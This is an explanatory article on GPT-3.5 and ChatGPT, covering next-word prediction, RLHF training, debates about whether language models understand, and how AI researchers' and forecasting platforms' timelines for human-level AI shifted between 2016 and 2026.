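# GPT-3.5, apparent machine understanding and the revision of AI timelines

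## GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and the terms of the dispute

GPT-3.5 is a series of large language models that the American company OpenAI released in 2022. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5, to the public. Over the following year, many AI researchers, forecasters and ordinary users came to expect advanced AI sooner than they had before, and many of them said this was because ChatGPT seemed to understand them.

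This raises the question of what moved the forecasts, and by how much, and the separate question of whether fluent output is evidence of understanding at all. The two are easy to confuse because the models improved in the same year that far more people first tried one. Greater public exposure could therefore look like a jump in capability, and neither can be converted into a forecast date without further assumptions.

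### Predicting the next word

A language model assigns probabilities to text. The usual method, which *Scaling Language Models* (2021) sets out, splits the probability of a passage into a product with one factor for each token (a word or a piece of one):

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of a token given everything before it. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. To write, the model picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

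*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that this procedure can produce a model that performs many tasks, though nothing in it is specific to questions, answers or users. The model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, most of them from the web. GPT-3 receives a task as part of its input text, and its parameters don't change. For example, if the text gives a few English sentences, each with its French translation, and ends with another English sentence, the most likely continuation is French. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction and 71.2% after seeing some worked examples.

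Brown and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage. It scored 76.2% on the bare passages and 86.4% when they laid the passages out as fill-in-the-blank exercises with solved examples on top. The parameters were identical in both runs, but only the exercise layout showed that exactly one word should follow. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, found that GPT-3 mostly stopped producing usable answers when they removed the word "Answer" from the end of their prompts. So a newcomer who typed a plain question into GPT-3 in 2020 could easily have underestimated it.

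### Training on human preferences

OpenAI's customers wanted a model that did what they asked without such tricks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built one from GPT-3, called it InstructGPT, and described it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), further training that rewards answers people rank highly. They hired about 40 contractors as labellers and followed four steps.

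1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, some from customers and some of their own, about 13,000 in all. GPT-3 then trained on these demonstrations, which taught it to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.
3. A second network, the reward model, learned from the comparisons to give any answer a score.
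4. The imitation model wrote answers to about 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifted the parameters towards answers with higher scores. ("Policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the outputs, here the language model.) This step used no human labels.

The scores have a definite meaning. If answers A and B score r(A) and r(B), the reward model's estimate of the chance that a labeller prefers A is

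1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means 88%. In the fourth step the model does not simply maximise this score. For a prompt x and an answer y, PPO maximises

r(x, y) − β log [ P_new(y | x) / P_imitation(y | x) ]

where the second term is a penalty that grows as the new model drifts from the imitation model, and β sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the labellers. A language model that pushes too hard on the approximation ends up with answers that score well and that people dislike. In the main version Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training text, since RLHF on its own had lowered scores on several standard language tests.

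The labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples to steer it. Because prompts meant for InstructGPT might have handicapped GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and got much the same result. Labellers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

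The improvement was partly in accuracy. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters had not been trained on more text or retained more of it. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) says the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training. Human preference for a model can therefore rise steeply while the model's knowledge stays the same or even shrinks, and anyone basing a forecast on their impression of a chatbot has to take this into account.

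### The models of 2022

OpenAI published long papers on GPT-3 and InstructGPT, but little more than an index of model names for GPT-3.5. Ye and colleagues used the company's documentation to work out how the models were derived from one another. The main line of development is as follows.

| Model | Starting point | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci (2020) | none | Next-word prediction; this is GPT-3 |
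| text-davinci-001 | davinci | Fine-tuning on demonstrations and on top-rated model answers |
| code-davinci-002 (2022) | a descendant of GPT-3, details undisclosed | Text plus billions of lines of program code |
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | code-davinci-002 | Fine-tuning as for text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 (November 2022) | text-davinci-002 | RLHF with PPO |
| ChatGPT (30 November 2022) | a GPT-3.5 model that OpenAI did not specify | RLHF with added dialogues |

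Even specialists were mistaken at the time about which model they were using and how OpenAI had trained it. OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before ChatGPT appeared (AIwire, 2022), so people who had used text-davinci-002 for months did not know that they were no longer using GPT-3. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that its author spent months telling dozens of people that RLHF caused the model's odd habits, then learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF on it. OpenAI's only hint had been a footnote about a "similar but slightly different" method. The first GPT-3.5 model trained with true RLHF was text-davinci-003, which came out in the same week as ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2022).

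OpenAI has not explained how the training of code-davinci-002 differed from GPT-3's, except to say that it used text and code from before the last quarter of 2021. It also has not listed the tasks in its fine-tuning data. On a few tasks, gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of the chat model that OpenAI sold to developers, did worse than text-davinci-003, and Ye and colleagues could only guess that this was because it was smaller.

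### New ability, or easier access to old ability

Of the changes between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, training on code is the most likely to have added ability. In an essay they began eight days after ChatGPT's release, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) suspected that it accounted for part of the improvement from the -001 to the -002 models, especially in chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in written steps. The idea is plausible because code is consistent and highly structured, and a variable defined on line 3 may matter on line 300.

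Later evidence on whether training on code improves reasoning is mixed. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model of 2.6 billion parameters trained on text and code beat a text-only model of the same size on most reasoning tasks. But it had also seen about 42 billion tokens, against 26.5 billion for the text-only model. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen pointed out this flaw in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) and ran a cleaner test. They trained small models from scratch on mixtures with different shares of code, once with the total amount of data fixed and once with the amount of ordinary language fixed. More code improved arithmetic and tasks with formally structured output, but tended to hurt tasks that depend on grammar or on facts about the world. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which called the general hypothesis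 "popular yet unverified", also found a gain in mathematics. Code training before the mathematical training raised one score from 13.1% to 15.3%, and another, where the model could use tools, from 11.4% to 17.4%.

Training on code probably helped GPT-3.5 with step-by-step and formal problems, but how much of the jump it explains is unknown. Petty and colleagues' models had 374 million parameters, and GPT-3 has more than 400 times as many. Outsiders can no longer check the original models, because OpenAI withdrew davinci and all three text-davinci models in January 2024.

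Instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a model to do what a prompt asks, is harder to classify. If OpenAI was right that it unlocked abilities GPT-3 already had, it added little knowledge. But the tuned model could reliably answer a plain request, which GPT-3 could not. Evaluators also preferred its output to that of a well-prompted GPT-3 in 71% of comparisons, which suggests that clever prompting would not have closed the gap. This counts as a new ability, though most of what it drew on was already in GPT-3.

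Adding RLHF to instruction tuning did much less to raise test scores. Ye and colleagues ran six models on 21 datasets of standard language tasks and found that text-davinci-003 did about as well as text-davinci-002 on most of them and worse on two kinds of task. In one test, the models had to judge whether a review was favourable about a particular feature of a laptop. Without worked examples, text-davinci-001 scored 85.2%, text-davinci-003 83.8% and gpt-3.5-turbo 85.6%. The raw code-davinci-002 scored 92.9%, though on only 100 items. Ye and colleagues concluded that RLHF mainly makes answers more human-like. Their tests are narrow labelling exercises, which do not measure the open-ended writing and brainstorming that made up about 57% of customer requests by Ouyang and colleagues' count.

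The remaining differences were the chat format and the price. To train ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) had trainers write conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, mixed these with the InstructGPT data and repeated the RLHF procedure. The answers were noticeably different. When asked about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he had been very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he died in 1506 and then answered as if he had made the trip. Liam Fedus, one of the people who built ChatGPT, recalled in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* that the team had added some conversational data, "tuned the training process a bit", and did not want to oversell the result as a fundamental advance. OpenAI had released the earlier models through an interface for software developers, whereas people could use ChatGPT for free by typing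 into a web page.

Neither change made the underlying model much more capable, but they changed who encountered it and how. Fu and colleagues wrote that ChatGPT went well beyond what many researchers had expected from GPT-3. People who knew the models in between disagree about whether it should have surprised them.

### What it would mean for a model to understand

People who disagree about whether ChatGPT understands them often use "understands" in different senses. In *Machine understanding*, a review by cognitive scientists, a philosopher and a computer scientist, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) ask that every claim take the form "S understands T". S might be LLMs as a class, one trained model, or a model together with the person who prompts it. T might be English grammar, falling bodies, or the user's grief. Specifying both S and T resolves much of the disagreement.

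They distinguish two main accounts of the remaining term, "understand". An ability-based account defines understanding by what a system can do, while a model-based account defines it by what the system has inside, such as a representation of how things depend on one another. Some philosophers also require, on either account, that the system acquired its ability through the right kind of contact with the thing understood, or that it has conscious experience.

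Their central example compares two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a table of recorded observations. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION scores lower because it ignores air resistance. For a two-second fall it gives 19.6 metres, but a real object falls slightly less far, and LOOK-UP contains the measured distance.

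Whether LOOK-UP or EQUATION understands falling bodies better depends on what understanding is. If it is success on the test, LOOK-UP understands them better, by seven points. On a model-based account, EQUATION does, because it contains the relation between time and distance (distance grows with the square of time), while LOOK-UP's table contains only pairs of numbers. Both verdicts rest on the same facts, but on the model-based account the score is only evidence of understanding, and in this case it is misleading.

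The ability-based account has a good reply, however. Ask about 2.5 seconds, a time that is not in the table. EQUATION gives 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP gives nothing. Someone who counts success on new cases among the relevant abilities will also rank EQUATION first, without ever looking inside. Most people who build tests for AI do care about new cases, so the accounts come apart less often in practice than the 83 and 76 suggest. They still part ways over a table so large that no tester ever finds a gap in it. (The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block built famous thought experiments on machines of roughly this kind.)

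Both accounts have trouble with evidence. Researchers who look for a representation inside a network may find one that has no influence on what the network does, and Chen and colleagues note that we would hesitate to say a person who constantly misapplied Newton's law understood it, whatever a brain scan showed. Researchers who rely on tests have to infer a general ability from a finite list of right answers. They also face Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. This problem is acute for ChatGPT because RLHF makes human approval the target of training, so its users' approval is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be for a system that nobody had trained to please. OpenAI conceded part of this in its launch post, which listed "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers" among the model's faults and attributed its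 wordiness partly to trainers who preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive.

Chatbots could fool people without RLHF. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a program called ELIZA. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence using a rule attached to that keyword, swapped "my" for "your", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If it found no keyword, it produced something like a request to go on. In its best-known version it played a psychotherapist, which was a shrewd choice because a therapist can answer a remark about a boat by asking about the boat without seeming ignorant of boats. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him write the program, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

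The tendency to credit a machine with understanding because its language seems human is now called the ELIZA effect, after the program. ELIZA is a useful case because the two accounts agree about it: it could do almost nothing and had almost no internal machinery, yet it still gave the impression of understanding. That impression therefore can't be treated as proof. But GPT-3.5 could translate, summarise and write working code, which no list of keyword rules does, so the ELIZA case does not show that ChatGPT was the same kind of program.

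### What the forecasts are about

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. People usually quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, which leaves out much of the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% by 2030 and 50% by 2060, then after a month with ChatGPT gives 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. The median moves ten years earlier, but the doubled probability for 2030 may matter more to someone worried about the near term. For groups, a single median is also ambiguous, because the median of the members' medians may differ from the median of their pooled distribution.

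The stated level of AI varies just as much. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broad human-level ability, but nearly every forecaster defines that ability differently, so an AGI date means little without its definition. Surveys of researchers use two stricter terms. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL concerns what is feasible, so it could arrive while most people still have jobs.

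Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, and forecasters often define it by a threshold of economic growth. Any kind of AI system that had this effect would count. TAI could come before AGI if narrower systems sped up research enough, or well after it if cost or law kept general systems out of use.

ChatGPT is stronger evidence about some of these than others. If someone's definition of AGI includes passing for a human in conversation, ChatGPT was direct evidence that part of the target was close. It was much weaker evidence that FAOL was close, because FAOL covers plumbers and surgeons as well as copywriters.

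## Surveys of AI researchers on timelines, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran nearly the same survey of AI researchers in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, asking about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). The first two surveys came before ChatGPT's release and the third came after it. Between 2022 and 2023, the year by which researchers as a group gave HLMI an even chance moved 13 years earlier, and the year for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. The HLMI date had moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. The surveys are good evidence that opinion shifted, but much weaker evidence that ChatGPT was the reason, and the size of the shift depends heavily on the question.

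### Who answered, and what they were answering

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys and compares them with the 2016 one. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the previous year at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 738 responded. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could find an address for at those conferences and four other leading venues, and 2,778 responded. The response rates were similar, at 17% and 15%. The organisers offered everyone $50 in 2023 because a pilot that year had shown that payment helped (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023).

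Most respondents saw only some of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL), while about 250 people estimated when AI would be able to do each of 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. The organisers assigned the questions at random, so a large gap between two groups' answers reflects differences in the questions rather than the respondents.

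The questions about dates came in two versions. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that HLMI would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years (for FAOL, 10, 20 and 50). Each person got the same version throughout.

Either version yields three points on a curve that gives the probability of arrival by each future year. The points fall in different places in the two versions, so to combine them Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three points into a complete curve. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves for waiting times with two adjustable numbers, one for the curve's shape and one that stretches it along the time axis. For each respondent they chose the gamma curve F that made the sum of squared errors

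[p₁ − F(t₁)]² + [p₂ − F(t₂)]² + [p₃ − F(t₃)]²

as small as possible, where each p is a probability and t is the number of years that goes with it. They then averaged the n curves year by year:

F_group(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_n(t)] / n

The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%. A typical respondent might not give that date. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 50% and 95%, the group's date is 2047, just as it would be if all three had said 50%. The 2023 survey counted "never" as 100 million years, which lowers the average for every year of interest.

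A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't fit three points exactly, and some of the fits are bad. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found one respondent who gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But when he replaced the gamma curves with ones that pass through all three points, the group's curve hardly changed.

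### The dates

| Survey | HLMI, 10% chance | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 10% chance | FAOL, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

(For the 2016 FAOL date, Grace and colleagues give both 2136 and 2138.)

The change from 2061 to 2060 is too small to be meaningful. According to the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), AI Impacts first published the 2022 date as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning later shifted it by a year.

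The 13-year drop that followed is too large to be sampling noise. Grace and colleagues checked it with Yuen's test, which compares averages after discarding the highest and lowest answers, so that answers of "never" don't distort the result much. Among respondents given the fixed-probabilities version, the average wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 than in 2022, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. For FAOL, the wait was 37.5 years shorter, with a much wider interval of 13 to 62 years.

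The 48-year drop for FAOL reflects a smaller change in opinion than its size suggests. Part of it reverses a 28-year rise between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, in which far fewer people answered the question (97 and 202). The group's probability curve is also nearly flat beyond its midpoint, so a modest change in probability can move the 50% date by decades. In Adamczewski's reconstruction of the 2023 result, the average probability of FAOL reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843.

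The 10% dates moved much less. The date for HLMI moved two years earlier between 2022 and 2023, but the dates for both milestones were still later in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers surveyed in 2023 were nonetheless more confident than those surveyed in 2016 that human-level machines would arrive by mid-century.

### The narrower tasks

Forecast dates for particular tasks moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as would be expected if researchers had concluded that AI in general was moving faster than they thought, but the change was small. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year earlier. Compared with 2016, however, 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about that year had moved later.

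Part of the explanation is that most of the tasks were already expected soon. In 2023 respondents expected all but six of the 39 to be feasible within ten years, and a forecast of eight years cannot shorten by thirteen. This does not explain why the forecasts for a third of the tasks moved later, or why those for the more distant tasks did not change. In the fixed-probabilities answers, for example, the average expected wait until AI could routinely prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was the same in both years.

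The tasks that did move have something in common. Going by Grace and colleagues' tests of the fixed-probabilities answers, the wait shortened by a statistically significant amount for seven of the 32. Five of the seven involve language:

- writing a novel or story that could make the New York Times bestseller list (6.1 years shorter)
- answering factual questions that have no settled answer (5.0 years)
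- transcribing accented speech in a noisy room (2.7 years)
- translating speech in a new language by learning from subtitled films (2.7 years)
- answering open-ended factual questions with the help of the web (2.3 years)

The exceptions were making a video of a scene from a new angle and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot. Among four occupations on the survey, the expected wait for full automation fell by about 22 years for AI researchers but did not fall for truck drivers.

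This pattern is what one would expect if language models had caused the change. But with 32 tests, one or two would come out significant by chance alone, and the pattern doesn't show which language model might have been responsible.

### How much depends on the wording

In all three surveys, the fixed-years version of the questions produced later dates than the fixed-probabilities version. In 2023, the aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 34 years away among respondents who named probabilities for given years, and 17 years away among those who named years for given probabilities. Nobody knows which version better reflects what researchers believe, so AI Impacts weights them equally.

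This gap also appears in the raw answers, which Adamczewski tabulated, so the curve fitting did not create it. In the fixed-probabilities version, the median respondent gave 20 years for a 50% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years version, the median respondent gave HLMI a 30% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 40.

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger still, at 69 years in 2023. The definitions imply that there should be almost no gap, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes it, but their preprint suggests a few possibilities: only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, the FAOL question came after several about specific jobs, such as surgeon, which may have made respondents more cautious,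 and some respondents may have estimated when workplaces would adopt AI instead of when automation would be feasible.

A change of wording can therefore move these forecasts further than they moved between August 2022 and October 2023. This is a serious problem for quoting 2047 as the date experts expect. It is less of a problem for the claim that expectations moved, because AI Impacts used the same wordings each time, and a constant bias cancels out when the surveys are compared. Also, even the longer of the two waits in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined figure of 37 years from 2022.

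Other reasonable analyses give different dates. When Adamczewski pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers and took the median respondent's probability for each year, rather than the mean, which AI Impacts uses, the 2023 data gave an even chance by 2073. Respondents disagreed widely, with the middle half putting the chance of full automation by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. For FAOL by 2100, answers clustered near zero and near certainty, so few respondents held a view close to the average.

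Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey's preprint and found seven that reported a date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) or full automation of labor (FAOL). Six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. People who learned of the survey second-hand probably heard that experts expected human-level AI by 2047, but not that the survey also gave 2116 for FAOL.

### Did the sample change instead of the opinions?

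AI Impacts drew a new sample for each survey, and the 2023 sample came from six venues instead of two. If authors at the four added venues had always expected HLMI sooner than those at the original two, the average forecast would have moved earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

Grace and colleagues tested this by splitting the 2023 respondents according to where they had published. HLMI dates differed by about three months between respondents who had published at the two original conferences and the rest, and FAOL dates by about six years. Both gaps are far too small to explain the drop. Newcomers to the field could also have contributed, since each round covers only people who published in the previous year, but respondents' HLMI forecasts did not vary significantly with how long they had worked in the field.

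The 15% who answered may also differ from the 85% who didn't. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views about risk. The team also looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. Industry researchers were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People in Asia were somewhat less likely to answer than the average invitee. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than other respondents, so a representative survey might have produced an earlier date. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI would arrive, so people with a strong interest in the subject did not dominate the sample.

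In her October 2025 *FAQ* on the surveys, Katja Grace, who leads them, still lists non-response bias and the inconsistency of the experts' predictions among their real weaknesses. The comparison between 2022 and 2023 depends on whether that bias changed. ChatGPT made AI a subject of public argument, which could have prompted responses from people who would have ignored the same email a year earlier. The similar response rates make a large effect of this kind less likely but don't rule it out.

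### What a before-and-after comparison can show about cause

Even if the shift in opinion was real, it is hard to attribute to ChatGPT. That would require knowing what researchers would have said in October 2023 if OpenAI had never released it, and there is no comparison group of researchers who had not heard of it. The closest baseline is the period from 2016 to 2022, when the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) hardly changed. This suggests that something unusual happened between August 2022 and October 2023, but ChatGPT was only one of many developments in what AI Impacts called "an eventful fourteen months".

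The preprint lists GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and Anthropic's first two Claude models alongside ChatGPT. In the same period, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, prominent researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Researchers could have changed their forecasts because of a model's abilities, the public worry of respected colleagues, or a guess that more money would now flow into the field. The survey had no question about whether ChatGPT had changed respondents' minds, so the 13-year shift cannot be divided among these causes.

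The earlier forecasts for language tasks make an open letter a slightly less likely explanation, because it is hard to see why a letter would have shortened forecasts for writing a bestselling novel but not for driving a truck. GPT-4 remains as plausible an explanation as ChatGPT, because OpenAI released it in March 2023 and every respondent in October had had time to try it or read about it.

The forecast date for HLMI also did not shift in response to GPT-3, which had been public for two years when the 2022 survey opened. Researchers at NeurIPS and ICML were better placed than almost anyone to know about the model. The surveys fit two explanations. These researchers may have known GPT-3 well and found it unimpressive as a step towards HLMI, or many of them may have worked on other things and first used a language model when ChatGPT came out. If the second explanation is right, part of the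 13-year shift reflects exposure to abilities that already existed.

Another survey result suggests that researchers were not simply extrapolating from their own work. AI Impacts asked them whether progress in their own area had been faster in the first or the second half of their time in it. The share who said the second half was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The rise from 2022 to 2023 was small compared with the fall in the HLMI date, although one exceptional year would not necessarily change how someone compares the two halves of their time in an area.

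### The picture in 2026

AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, but Grace was still describing its results as "coming soon" in October 2025. More recent forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that computer scientists, economists and other experts answer the panel's monthly surveys. Members of the public also answer them, as do superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting world events.

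Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median expert's date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

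The superforecasters' 2047 is the same year that AI Impacts found for HLMI in 2023, but this is a coincidence. The two projects define their targets differently in almost every respect:

| | HLMI (AI Impacts) | AGI (LEAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Every task, physical work included | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation |
| Standard to beat | Human workers | A professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance |
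| Cost | Lower than human workers' | Up to five times that of equivalent human labour |
| Status | Feasible | Commercially available |
| Who decides | The respondent's own judgement | More than half of LEAP's panellists agree that it exists |

LEAP's target is easier to reach in that it leaves out physical work, tolerates a higher cost and allows a tenth of the tasks to fail. The other differences make it harder, since a company could have such a system in its laboratory for a year before selling it, and panellists could still disagree after that about whether it qualified. Forecasts that depend on a panel's later verdict are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its account of an earlier LEAP question of this kind after a reader pointed out an error, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

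The LEAP dates are also conditional on AGI arriving this century, whereas AI Impacts' average includes the people who answered "never". LEAP's experts put the chance of AGI this century at 80%, so an overall chance of 50% corresponds to 62.5% on their conditional timeline. That is midway between their 50% point in 2050 and their 75% point in 2065, which puts their unconditional 50% point at roughly 2057. The ten-year gap between the surveys is little evidence that experts have lengthened their timelines since 2023, because LEAP asked different people, including economists, about a different event. Even a change of version within a single survey makes a difference of 17 years.

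LEAP has one advantage over the AI Impacts surveys because it returns to the same people. Its eighth wave repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-point scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century", like electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A new sample can't explain this change, but it is small and concerns AI's impact, not the date of AGI, which the Forecasting Research Institute reports for only one wave. The upward revision was at least in the right direction, since *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, October 2026) found that AI experts' forecasts for the previous 18 months had been too slow.

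Later waves covered other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the ninth wave, on catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, and the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the tenth, on possible benefits. The AGI dates from spring 2026 therefore appear to be the panel's latest.

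## Forecasting platforms and contests: when the predicted dates moved

The AI Impacts surveys of 2022 and 2023 were fourteen months apart, so they cannot show whether opinion moved before or after ChatGPT's release. Forecasting platforms can, because their users revise predictions from day to day. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast, the expected date for a modest form of general AI shifted earlier by about 14 years between the spring and the end of October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and by another two or three years afterwards. For a more demanding form of general AI, about two-thirds of the shift came before the release, so ChatGPT cannot have caused most of the change in either forecast.

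### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus combines its users' probability distributions into a "community prediction", and the date people quote is its median. A user called Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, posed the easier of its two main questions about AGI. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces the criteria. One system must be able to:

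- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation, of the kind that would win the silver prize in the Loebner chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense settles what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
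- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

The system also has to be unified enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for instance, so a set of four specialised programs would not count.

The stricter question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), has a harder set of tests, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies in full. The Turing test lasts two hours, allows images and audio, and is adversarial, meaning that the judges do their best to unmask the machine. Given a suitable robot body, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from instructions. It must average 90% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level, with no subject below 75%. And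 it must solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS with its first answer. (The 75% minimum is missing from the copy that Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* saved in March 2026, so the target has become slightly easier.)

Neither set of criteria mentions understanding, so someone could expect both milestones within five years and still think that a system that met them would understand nothing. The criteria also limit how much ChatGPT should have changed the forecasts. The version that OpenAI released in November 2022 handled only text. It was good evidence about the conversation test and some evidence about the Winograd schemas, but it could not look at an exam page, play an Atari game or build a model car.

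### The dates from 2021 to 2026

Several people recorded the Metaculus dates as they changed. A commenter under *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) said the date for the weak question peaked at 2047 in October 2021. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) reported that the date had drifted around the 2040s for about a year and then dropped to 2033 in a week. The blog post New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022) gives a series of readings from April to December 2022. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023) gives the last readings before ChatGPT. The first readings after GPT-4 are in Chris_Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023) and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

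| When | Weakly general AI | General AI (stricter) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 2047 | | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 | The Decoder |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | | Astral Codex Ten |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 | | New Savanna |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | Hadshar |
| *30 November 2022* | *ChatGPT released* | | |
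| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 | | New Savanna |
| *14 March 2023* | *GPT-4 released* | | |
| 24 March 2023 | about 2025 | about 2033 | Chris_Leong |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 | The Decoder |
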